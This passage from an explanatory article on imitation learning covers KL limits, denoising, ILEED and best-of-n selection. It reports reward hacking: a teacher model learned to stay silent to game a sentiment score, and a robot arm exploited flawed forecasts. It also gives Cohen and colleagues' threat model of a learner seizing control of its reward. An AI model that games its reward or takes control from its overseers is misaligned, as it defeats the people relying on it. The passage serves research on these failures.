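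The online post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises the more practical objection that selection takes a lot of computation. Each further bit of selection doubles the number of samples needed, so 10 bits take about 1,000 samples and 20 bits take about a million. Developers might do better to train a larger model. A commenter suggested that they could do the sampling just once and train a second model on the selected outputs. The post also warns that a model of human behavior may be a poor stand-in for people. This problem is more serious, and it applies to KL limits too.

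### Staying close to the imitator without staying close to the person

Each of these limits compares the new policy with the base policy. But the safety case for imitation is about the person, and the base policy is only a model of that person.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show that a policy can stay close to an imitator and still be far from the person imitated. Training the imitator keeps the KL divergence *of the person from the imitator* small, which hardly restricts the probability that the imitator gives to things the person never does. A limit on reinforcement learning then keeps the divergence of the new policy from the imitator small. Keeping both divergences small does not limit the divergence of the new policy from the person.

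Suppose an accountant would never falsify a ledger, and an imitator gives falsification a probability of one in a million. The accountant's KL divergence from the imitator is then one millionth of a nat. If reinforcement learning raises the probability to one in 1,000, the new policy's KL divergence from the imitator is 0.006 nats. Both divergences are tiny, but the new policy's KL divergence from the accountant is infinite, because the accountant gives falsification zero probability.

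One might hope that a better imitator would solve this. Cohen and colleagues therefore study an ideal one, a *Bayesian imitator*. It weights hypotheses as the imitator that asks for help does, but its list contains every computer program that might describe the person, and it averages their predictions instead of taking the lowest. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its initial weight. Their proof that even this imitator is an unreliable anchor goes as follows:

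1. Take any program that fits the person's behavior so far.
2. Add an instruction to it: once some event *E* has happened, do whatever achieves a nearly maximal score. The new program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, so it starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the old one.
3. Until *E* happens for the first time, the two programs make identical predictions. No amount of data can change the ratio between their weights.
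4. When *E* does happen, at least about 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight therefore belongs to programs that now pursue the score.
5. A reinforcement learner can adopt that behavior outright. Its KL divergence from the imitator is at most about Δ bits, however long it goes on acting.

The extra length is

$$\Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi)+d$$

where *K* is the length of the shortest program that computes something, *U* is the score, *v* is the level of performance that the learner aims for, ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and *d* is a small constant. A score that just adds up rewards has a very short program. If the event is also easy to describe, Δ is small. With Δ at 20 bits, for example, a total budget of 14 nats would be enough for the rest of the program's life.

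More demonstrations help surprisingly little. As they accumulate, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, so the next one is more complex and Δ grows. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

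The theorem proves only that a high-scoring policy exists close to the ideal imitator, which no computer can run. A real learner would still have to find such a policy. The catastrophe also depends on the assumption that the only way to secure a nearly maximal reward forever is to take control of it from people. Cohen and his coauthors consider this assumption fairly plausible.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

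To test whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. Both the base policy and the student were Mixtral, an open model then close to the state of the art. After each student reply, a small program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received the rating as its reward. A conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The teacher had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the entire conversation, and the design of its network prevented it from exceeding that budget.

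With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then gave empty replies too, which count as neutral and score 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, so that more of these exchanges fit into the conversation. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several empty replies, the base policy itself predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher also shifted towards empty replies but could not produce them as reliably.

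A budget of 10 nats is enough for the trained policy to always do something that the base policy does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond to a remark such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They conclude that the trained policy probably diverged further from human behavior than from the base policy's imitation of it. This is a guess, since nobody counted such conversations in Mixtral's training data. Broken transcripts with blank lines may make silent replies more common in internet text than they are among real teachers.

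When conversations were longer but the total KL budget was the same, the 10-nat teacher was silent about as often as before and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often, even though the average KL divergence per token had fallen. Developers who watch the per-token figure could easily miss this change. GPT-3.5, another language model, rated the untrained teacher's transcripts above the 10-nat teacher's in 85 percent of comparisons and above the 20-nat teacher's in 89 percent.

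The experiment supports the part of the argument about simple, low-effort behavior that a learner can amplify. It does not test the claim that the best way to maximize a score will be simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. The teaching got worse, but the result was not dangerous.

### Using the cautious imitator as the anchor

The proposed remedy is to measure distance from the imitator that asks for help. Cohen and his coauthors sum up this change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". As long as this imitator keeps the correct hypothesis, it is never more likely than the person to take a given action itself, so a policy's KL divergence from the person is no larger than its KL divergence from the imitator. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the person, and an action that the person would never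 take stays impossible.

The cautious imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, so in some situations no policy is close to it. The reinforcement learner must then be allowed to decline to act and, ideally, ask a person to take over. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2022 that if the person does take over then, the imitator's total KL divergence from the person over *t* steps grows no faster than *t*^(2/3), so the average per step shrinks toward zero. But the constant in this bound is large. With two possible actions, α = 0.01 and an initial weight of 0.1 for the correct hypothesis, the bound falls below 1 nat per step only after about a billion steps.

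KL divergence has this weakness even with a perfect anchor. A policy whose divergence from the person is ten nats could still be certain to do something that the person would do once in 22,000 lifetimes. A limit on the density ratio would be stricter. If the new policy never gave an attempt more than *k* times the cautious imitator's probability, an event that the person would cause with probability *p* would have a probability of at most *kp* in the attempts that the program completes alone.

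Neither version is available yet, because nobody knows how to approximate the cautious imitator at the scale of a modern language model. Training several models and using the lowest probability among them might be a start. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse this when a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every plausible account of what the person would do.

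## Can an imitator beat its teachers without any reward?

An imitator can outperform everyone it learned from if they make different mistakes and it consistently does what they do most often. Zhang and colleagues proved that an exact copy of a pool of demonstrators can never beat the best of them, but they also showed that lowering the copy's temperature after training can get around this limit.

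### What the temperature does

A temperature τ turns a policy π into a new policy:

$$\pi_\tau(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{b}\pi(b\mid s)^{1/\tau}}$$

When τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. With a lower τ, the formula raises every probability to a power greater than 1, which shrinks small probabilities by a larger factor than big ones, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the limit as τ approaches zero, the imitator always takes the most likely action, which is called *greedy choice*.

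Suppose a chess player in some position picks the right move 60 percent of the time and each of four wrong moves 10 percent of the time. At τ = 0.5 the formula squares each probability, giving 0.36 for the right move and 0.01 for each wrong one. Dividing by their sum, 0.40, gives the right move a probability of 90 percent and each wrong move 2.5 percent. The error rate falls from 40 percent to 10 percent, although nobody told the program which move was right.

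The arithmetic is the same if the popular move is a blunder. If players make a mistake 60 percent of the time, the program makes it 90 percent of the time, and always under greedy choice. Lowering the temperature therefore helps only where the most common action is a good one. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that every sufficiently low temperature beats the best demonstrator if and only if greedy choice does. Their formula for temperature differs slightly from the usual one above, but both lead to greedy choice as the temperature approaches zero, and the proof relies only on that.

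### Why scattered errors cancel out

The simplest case is a single noisy demonstrator, who takes the best action with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks at random from all the available actions. With five actions and ρ = 0.5, this is the player in the example. Half the time he knows the right move, and the other half he guesses, which adds a lucky 10 percent to the right move and 10 percent to each wrong one. (Developers sometimes add such noise on purpose, to produce worse demonstrations that they can rank, but here it is the demonstrator's own.)

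Random guesses favor no particular mistake, so the best action remains the most frequent for any ρ below 1. Someone who guesses 99 percent of the time picks the best of five actions 20.8 percent of the time and each of the others 19.8 percent. An imitator that learned these frequencies and always chose the most frequent action would play perfectly. However, the proof assumes unlimited data, and a real learner would need thousands of records of the same position to detect a gap of one percentage point.

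Zhang and colleagues also prove that the method works for a pool of specialists who are each perfect in one area and guess uniformly at random everywhere else. With ten specialists and five actions, nine of the specialists are guessing in any given area, but the pooled copy still assigns a probability of 28 percent to the right action and 18 percent to each wrong one.

Greedy choice has been compared to a majority vote among the demonstrators, but the imitator averages their probabilities, so the right answer can win even if no demonstrator gives it most of the time. Suppose two players each find the right move 40 percent of the time, and otherwise one makes a bad rook move and the other a bad pawn move. The right move then averages 40 percent and each bad move 30 percent, so greedy choice is right every time. If both players made the same bad rook move 60 percent of the time, that move would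 average 60 percent and greedy choice would always be wrong.

### Chess players below a rating cap

To test this on human play, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on written records of chess games. From about a billion Lichess games played in 2023, they gave each model only games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character of the record, without being given the players' ratings, the rules or a picture of the board. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, which the team had rated through games against Maia. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

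At a near-greedy temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though another passage in the paper gives a figure nearer 1450 for the model with the cap of 1000. A lead of 450 points means that this model would score more than 90 percent of the points against the strongest players in its training data. The model with the cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap.

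Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to a lack of variety in the players' moves. In positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, moves varied most among players under the 1000 cap, less under the 1300 cap and least under the 1500 cap. They think a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. Presumably the 2000-rated player knows things that the 1500-rated player doesn't arrive at even by accident.

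That explanation is plausible, but three datasets are little evidence, and the measurement leaves out most of the middle game. Alternatively, a network of this size may be unable to play much above 1500 without seeing the board, whatever games it learns from. Training the same network on stronger players' games would help tell the two explanations apart.

The model with the lowest cap apparently improved at low temperature by avoiding occasional blunders. In 100 of its games, Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning to compare each low-temperature move with moves the model might have made at a temperature of 1. The lower temperature raised the average chance from 37.8 to just under 40 percent, and in some positions it added more than five percentage points. The model still chose Stockfish's top-ranked move only 30 percent of the time, up from 23 percent. The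 team cautions that these results are not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

### Learning from specialists

Chess players all face similar positions, whereas people usually write about what they know. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish denoising from two other ways a model that imitates many people can outperform each of them. They tested all three in an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts that no language model could have seen before. Simulated writers, each with some false beliefs about this world, produced paragraphs about it. The team trained a language model on the paragraphs and had it complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

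Denoising works only if all the writers cover the same topics, the training data include every topic on the test, and the writers' errors are independent. In this experiment, each writer knew a fixed share of the facts and had an independent random error in place of each remaining fact. With 100 writers who each knew 20 percent of the facts, greedy decoding gave the right answer more than 80 percent of the time, because about 20 writers agreed on the truth about any given fact while the other 80 were spread over many falsehoods. At a temperature of 1, the model did about as well as a single writer.

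*Selection* drops the requirement that everyone cover the same topics. For two writers *a* and *b*, let *r*ₐ(*x*) and *r*ᵦ(*x*) be how well each answers question *x*, and let *g*ₐ(*x*) and *g*ᵦ(*x*) be the share of the text about *x* that each one wrote. Abreu and colleagues prove that an exact copy can beat both writers only if, on average over the test questions,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big]>0$$

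For an imitator to beat its teachers this way, the writer who is better on a question must also tend to write more about it. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 30 percent of the time in the other's, and each writes 80 percent of the text on their own field. Either would score 60 percent on a test split equally between the fields. A model that imitates their pooled text would score 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30, or 78 percent.

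This gain requires no change in temperature. It is consistent with the proof that an exact copy can't win, because that proof assumes every demonstrator is equally likely to answer any question. The condition alone does not guarantee a gain. If the lawyer were better at everything and wrote most of the text on every topic, the condition would hold, but the cryptographer's share of the text would keep the copy below the lawyer's level.

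In the experiment on selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 topics and varied how closely writers kept to the topics they knew. Accuracy rose as writers kept more closely to those topics. With enough writers, it came close to 100 percent, even when each writer knew only 1 percent of the facts.

*Generalization* tests a model on questions that no single demonstrator could answer. For example, one writer may know where Glimmerhold died and another who governs that place, but neither knows who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. The team trained a larger model on the individual facts and on 80,000 two-step questions that one writer could answer alone. On questions that required facts from two writers, the model was right 34 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing strategy. More varied phrasing raised this to 37 percent. When the model first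 wrote down the intermediate answer, its accuracy exceeded 60 percent, because each step was then a question that some writer could answer.

Abreu and colleagues attribute generalization to a preference for simple solutions. With enough two-step examples, a table of single facts plus a rule for chaining them is shorter than a list of every two-step answer. But the 80,000 examples already outnumber the 54,500 facts. Unless the chaining rule is very long, a learner that strictly preferred the shorter solution should have mastered the task, so an accuracy of 34 percent suggests that real networks have this preference only weakly.

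### Estimating whom to trust

A learner can make better use of demonstrations of mixed quality if each is labeled with who made it, even if the demonstrators' skill is unknown. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) presents ILEED, an algorithm that estimates the best policy and each demonstrator's skill together.

ILEED describes each situation *s* by a list of numbers *f*(*s*), which represent the skills it requires, and each demonstrator *i* by a matching list ω*ᵢ*, which represents how good that person is at each skill. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). The result ρ*ᵢ*(*s*) is the person's expertise in that situation. The algorithm then assumes that the person follows the best policy π with probability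 ρ*ᵢ*(*s*) and otherwise guesses among the |*A*| available actions:

$$\rho_i(s)=\sigma\big(f(s)\cdot\omega_i\big),\qquad \pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

Training goes as follows:

1. Start with arbitrary values for the shared policy and both kinds of skill list.
2. For each recorded action, calculate the probability π*ᵢ* that the demonstrator who took it would do so.
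3. Adjust the policy and the lists together to increase the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities.
4. Repeat until the fit stops improving. If there is time, start again from other values and keep the run with the best fit.
5. Use the shared policy π, without the guessing, as the finished imitator.

If every ρ*ᵢ* is 1, this is ordinary behavioral cloning. Otherwise, differentiating the logarithm shows that each record influences the shared policy with a weight of

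$$w=\frac{\rho_i\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\rho_i\,\pi(a\mid s)+(1-\rho_i)/|A|}$$

A record's weight is the probability that the demonstrator acted from skill rather than guessing. Suppose there are five actions and the current policy gives the recorded one a probability of 60 percent. The weight is then 0.96 if the demonstrator's expertise is 0.9, and 0.25 if it is 0.1.

Sometimes the data isn't enough to tell who is skilled. Suppose it comes from a single player who makes one move 60 percent of the time and four others 10 percent each. He may be an expert who deliberately varies his play, or someone who knows the best move half the time and otherwise guesses. Both descriptions fit his games equally well. Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can find the true policy if it already has the correct list of skills for every situation and the situations share skills in a suitable way, because a wrong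 estimate of someone's expertise in one situation would then conflict with the records from other situations.

"Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators" (ILEED) gives a small example with two demonstrators who have different strengths. In one situation, the first takes the best of three actions 80 percent of the time and the second 40 percent. In another, these rates are reversed. Plain imitation takes the best action 60 percent of the time in both situations, while ILEED matches the better demonstrator's 80 percent in each. Always taking the most likely action under plain imitation would reach 100 percent without estimating anyone's skill. This works whenever errors are purely random guesses, because averaging in guesses doesn't change which action is most common. Weighting demonstrators by skill should therefore matter most when data are scarce or when the best policy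 has to vary its actions.

A test with human demonstrators fits this expectation. Six people of varying skill gave 300 demonstrations of placing a square nut on a rod with a robot arm. Averaged over seven selections of this data, ILEED succeeded 66 percent of the time and the best form of plain imitation 62 percent. With all 300 demonstrations, both succeeded 78 percent of the time.

To see whether ILEED could combine different people's strengths, Beliaev and colleagues set three simulated tasks in a row and created three demonstrators, each an expert in one task. They varied how often the demonstrators acted well in the other two. The average rewards, out of a maximum of about 1, were:

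| Chance of acting well outside one's specialty | Best demonstrator | Plain imitation | ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

ILEED beat the best demonstrator by a wide margin when the specialists performed very poorly outside their specialties, but not when all the demonstrators were good at everything. In other tests, with noisy simulated demonstrators and 100 trials per task, ILEED beat the best demonstrator every time at crossing an empty room, 29 percent of the time when there were obstacles, and never when it had to fetch a key and unlock a door.

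ILEED's main weakness is its assumption that bad actions are random guesses. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the guesses with actions from a controller early in its training, which made the same kinds of mistake consistently. Six simulated demonstrators mixed these actions with those of a fully trained controller, which supplied between 10 and 90 percent of the total. ILEED then did no better than plain imitation overall, scoring higher with two of the four simulated robots and lower with the other two.

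Pan and colleagues train a classifier to tell which demonstrator an action came from. Since the demonstrators differ only in their mix of good and bad actions, the classifier can separate the two kinds, but it may get them the wrong way round. Demonstrations alone can't settle which kind is which, so an expert has to check a few of the labels. Pan and colleagues used five checks and found that one worked about as well. Their method then uses the estimated quality of each action as a reward for reinforcement learning. On a simulated four-legged robot, it scored 6,085 points, compared with 1,342 for plain imitation and 6,766 for the fully trained controller. The drawback is that a score now guides the training, so actions can become more common because they raise it.

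### What happens to rare actions

Neither lowering the temperature nor ILEED uses such a score, so both keep the safety property that no score rewards harmful means. An action becomes more common only because people already favored it, or because people who seemed skilled did.

The other property is that unlikely events stay unlikely. For a single choice, a lower temperature usually makes them even less likely. At τ = 0.5, the density ratio of an action is its original probability divided by the sum of all the squared probabilities. That sum is 0.4 in the 60 percent example. If the player also had a one-in-a-million chance of doing something terrible, that chance would fall to 2.5 in a trillion, and greedy choice would remove it.

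But an action's rarity matters only relative to the alternatives. Suppose people answer a question with one particular insult 2 percent of the time and with each of 196 harmless replies 0.5 percent of the time. Greedy choice would produce the insult every time, which is 50 times as often as people do (a density ratio of 50). Such cases may be common in language, because people can express the same harmless thought in hundreds of ways.

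Over a whole attempt, the bound can fail even if every single choice is an ordinary one. The table shows what happens to an action that the demonstrator takes 60 percent of the time, with four alternatives at 10 percent each, when the same choice comes up twenty times in a row:

| Temperature | Chance of the action in one choice | Chance of taking it all twenty times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the demonstrator) | 60% | 0.004% |
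| 0.5 | 90% | 12% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 94% |
| Greedy choice | 100% | 100% |

A technician who independently skips each of twenty safety checks 60 percent of the time would skip all twenty on about one job in 27,000. A greedy copy, which always takes his most common action, would skip all twenty on every job. The copy would never cut the wrong cable in a moment of confusion, as the technician might. Denoising thus protects against harm that takes one unusual act, but it can greatly increase harm that builds up from common ones.

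Repetition in language models may be a mild example. Programs that generate text often exclude unlikely words at each step, which, like a low temperature, favors common choices. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), ten models required to write to a fixed length fell into loops in 96 to 100 percent of their texts under five such rules, at a temperature of 1. Six newer models did so in 56 to 81 percent. People rarely write in loops, although each repetition may seem a likely continuation of the one before. The length requirement probably contributed to the looping, so these figures don't show how much of it came from excluding unlikely words.

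Generalization can also let a copy do something that no demonstrator could, even without a change in temperature. A copy of many authors might combine knowledge that was spread across them, so Cohen and Hutter's reply that a faithful copy lacks whatever knowledge its author lacked does not cover this case. The small model that Abreu and colleagues tested combined invented trivia unreliably, but it succeeded nearly twice as often when it could write down the intermediate step.

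## What changes when a score picks the best of several attempts?

Denoising favors whatever demonstrators already do often, but a score can also pick out good attempts that they rarely make. The simplest way to use a score is best-of-*n*, which takes *n* independent attempts from the unchanged imitator and keeps the one with the highest *proxy score*, a measurable number that may not match what people want.

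The score might be the number of tests a piece of code passes. For text, developers often use a *reward model*, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which one they would prefer. OpenAI used one with WebGPT, a language model that answers questions by searching the web. Choosing the best of four answers was enough to make people like the results significantly more, and the best of 64 beat a version that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI says this may be partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites.

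### How much likelier can a rare action become?

Let *F*(*x*) be the share of the base policy's attempts that score lower than attempt *x*, and assume that no two different attempts score the same. For *x* to win, one of the *n* draws must be *x* and the other *n* − 1 must all score lower. Any of the *n* draws could be the winner, so the new probability is

$$\pi_n(x)=n\,F(x)^{n-1}\,\pi_0(x)$$

(This treats each individual attempt as so rare that it never comes up twice among the *n* draws.) The density ratio is therefore *nF*^(*n*−1), which is at most *n* and comes close to *n* only at the very top of the ranking. With *n* = 64, an attempt with a middling score becomes more than 10¹⁷ times rarer, while about half of the winners come from the top 1 percent, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?*

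The KL divergence follows from the same formula. For attempts from the base policy, *F* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Writing *u* for that value gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n+(n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log u\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

because the last integral equals −1/*n*. A similar calculation gives a chi-squared divergence of (*n* − 1)²/(2*n* − 1).

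| *n* | Largest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence | Highest possible chance of a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 64 | 64 | 3.17 | 31 | 1 in 15,600 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 | 1 in 1,000 |

In practice, attempts often have tied scores. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL formula then gives an upper bound on the divergence. For example, if the score is pass or fail and half of all attempts pass, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, because selection can at most remove the failures.

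The limit on the density ratio holds whatever the score is. If a harmful event has probability *p* under the base policy, best-of-*n* can cause it only if at least one of the *n* draws contains it, and the chance of that is

$$1-(1-p)^n\;\le\;np$$

The score only decides which attempt is selected. If a harmful attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing on each draw, best-of-1,000 selects it at most 0.1 percent of the time, even if a saboteur designed the score to favor it. An arbitrary policy with the same KL divergence as best-of-1,000 could produce it 48 percent of the time.

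This protection runs out when *n* approaches 1/*p*. If one attempt in 1,000 is harmful, a set of 1,000 attempts includes a harmful one 63 percent of the time, and a set of 3,000 does 95 percent of the time. From then on, safety depends almost entirely on the score. As with quantilizers, the limits multiply if the system selects at every step. Taking the best of four at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence about a million times likelier.

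### A rising score and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimize a proxy score before performance on the true objective falls. Their base policies were GPT-3 language models trained to imitate human demonstrations. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the *gold* model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those comparisons. They optimized responses for a proxy, by best-of-*n* or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model.

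The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This is *over-optimization*. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the gains in gold score fitted two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α sets the early gain and β the strength of the decline, and each method has its own values. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and the gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at *n* = 19 (a KL divergence of 2 nats), best-of-*n* would be no better than the plain imitator at *n* of about 8,100 (8 nats). The curve for reinforcement learning falls more slowly after its peak, and the gain lasts until about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

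Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score suffered less as optimization increased. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. A larger base policy gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's.

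Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to achieve the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. In OpenAI's experience, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats of KL divergence before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-*n* would need around 60,000 attempts per answer to reach the same divergence.

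Random noise in the proxy does not explain the decline. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with the same spread, on average half of any gain in score is real and half is noise. Quality then rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues suspect that the reward model fails on unusual responses. For example, longer answers may be better in its training data, so it keeps giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Their experiment also leaves out the error in the gold model, which only approximates what people want.

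Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to find out how much more optimization a larger set of comparisons can support. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 responses. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their idealized model, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take about a trillion comparisons. The model also implies that developers can safely increase *n* roughly in proportion to the amount of relevant data. The exact form of the curve is less certain, because a plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest proxy almost equally well.

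### A robot with an unreliable forecast

Neither experiment measured harm, but Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, using a simulated robot arm. A fixed policy proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements. A forecasting program predicts the result of each and scores it for safety and progress. The arm carries out the highest-scoring sequence for five steps, and then the process repeats. Khattar and colleagues deliberately added errors to the forecasts, such as random errors of about 10 centimeters in object positions.

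Over 60 tasks, the results were:

| | Task completed safely | Safety rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, flawed forecasts | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, accurate forecasts | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, then, selection made the arm slightly safer even with a flawed score, but in some tasks it made the arm less safe. In one group of tasks near simulated people, the forecasts exaggerated how strongly the arm would respond to commands. The arm completed the task safely in 82 percent of runs with 30 candidates but 70 percent with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked this group because it showed the effect clearly, and each figure comes from only 50 runs.

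A separate test bears more directly on rare actions. Khattar and colleagues rejected every movement that the forecast marked as unsafe, then counted how often the arm's choice was unsafe anyway. On the same set of decisions, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 75 raised the count from 95 to 161. No filter that uses the same forecasts can remove these cases. Fifteen times as many candidates increased the count by only 70 percent, far less than the worst case. But the arm chooses up to 40 times in a run, so the limit on the density ratio for the whole run is 75⁴⁰, which is too large to be useful.

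### How much selection can an imperfect score support?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze best-of-*n* in terms of two quantities. One is the score's typical error ε, the square root of its average squared error on attempts from the base policy. The other is *coverage*, which describes how readily the base policy produces good attempts. For a good target policy π*, they measure it by the average density ratio

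$$C=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right]$$

A low *C* means good coverage. If an imitator solves a problem 10 percent of the time, a policy that always solves it in the same ways has *C* = 10. If the imitator succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, *C* is 10,000, and best-of-*n* needs about 10,000 draws to find a solution.

For a true reward between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that once *n* is large enough for the coverage, best-of-*n* falls short of the target policy by at most about

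$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

ignoring constant factors. The first term shrinks with *n*, because more draws are more likely to include a good attempt. The second grows because selection can make the attempts with the largest errors up to *n* times likelier. The average squared error can then grow *n*-fold, and the typical error by a factor of √*n*. Huang and colleagues also prove that the second term is realistic in the worst case, where quality really does fall that far.

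In this example, an imitator gives ordinary answers with a true value of 0.5 89.9 percent of the time, good answers with a true value of 0.9 10 percent of the time, and worthless answers with a true value of 0 the remaining 0.1 percent. The score is correct for ordinary and good answers but is a perfect 1 for worthless ones. The last row shows the alternative that Huang and colleagues propose.

| Method | Ordinary | Good | Worthless | Average true value |
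|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.54 |
| Best of 20 | 11.9% | 86.1% | 2.0% | 0.83 |
| Best of 50 | 0.5% | 94.6% | 4.9% | 0.85 |
| Best of 1,000 | 0% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 0.33 |
| Pessimistic rule, β = 0.04 | 0% | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.89 |

When no attempt is much likelier under the target policy than under the base policy, best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n* has a shortfall within a logarithmic factor of the lowest that any method can guarantee, which is on the order of ε√*C*. But the ratio of target to base likelihood can be low on average and still be enormous for a few attempts. The lowest shortfall that best-of-*n* can guarantee then shrinks only as ε^(2/3), so an error of 0.001 gives a shortfall of about 0.01 instead of 0.001.

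The trouble is that *n* does two jobs. Raising it finds better attempts but also gives the score's errors more influence. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which aims for the policy

$$\pi(x)=\pi_0(x)\,\max\left(0,\;\frac{\hat r(x)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where *r̂* is the score, β sets the degree of caution and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy has the highest possible average score after subtracting a penalty of β/2 times the chi-squared divergence defined earlier. The program carries it out in three steps:

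1. Draw *n* attempts and use their scores to estimate λ.
2. Go through a set of draws in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its score's excess over λ.
3. Return the first attempt that it accepts, or one further draw if it accepts none.

Under this rule, an attempt's density ratio rises linearly with its score. In the example, λ is about 0.505, so good answers become 9.9 times likelier and worthless ones 12.4 times likelier, however many attempts the program draws. For scores between 0 and 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1 + 1/β. Drawing more attempts therefore no longer weakens the protection against rare actions, although developers can still weaken it by choosing a small β.

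Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics problems with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini. With the weakest of four reward models, taking the best of 8,192 answers lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent compared with the plain model, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9 percent. With the strongest reward model, best-of-*n* raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the pessimistic rule raised it by 12.4 percent. The pessimistic rule therefore seems to help mainly when the score is poor. However, the comparison gives the pessimistic rule an advantage, because they reported its best setting of β but did not tune *n*. Many of the differences in their tests were also too small to be statistically reliable.

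Choosing β well requires some idea of how wrong the score is. Developers who can measure true quality on a sample of attempts could instead keep best-of-*n* and stop increasing *n* when true quality peaks, as *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty from the scores of unfamiliar responses.

### When extreme scores are mostly luck

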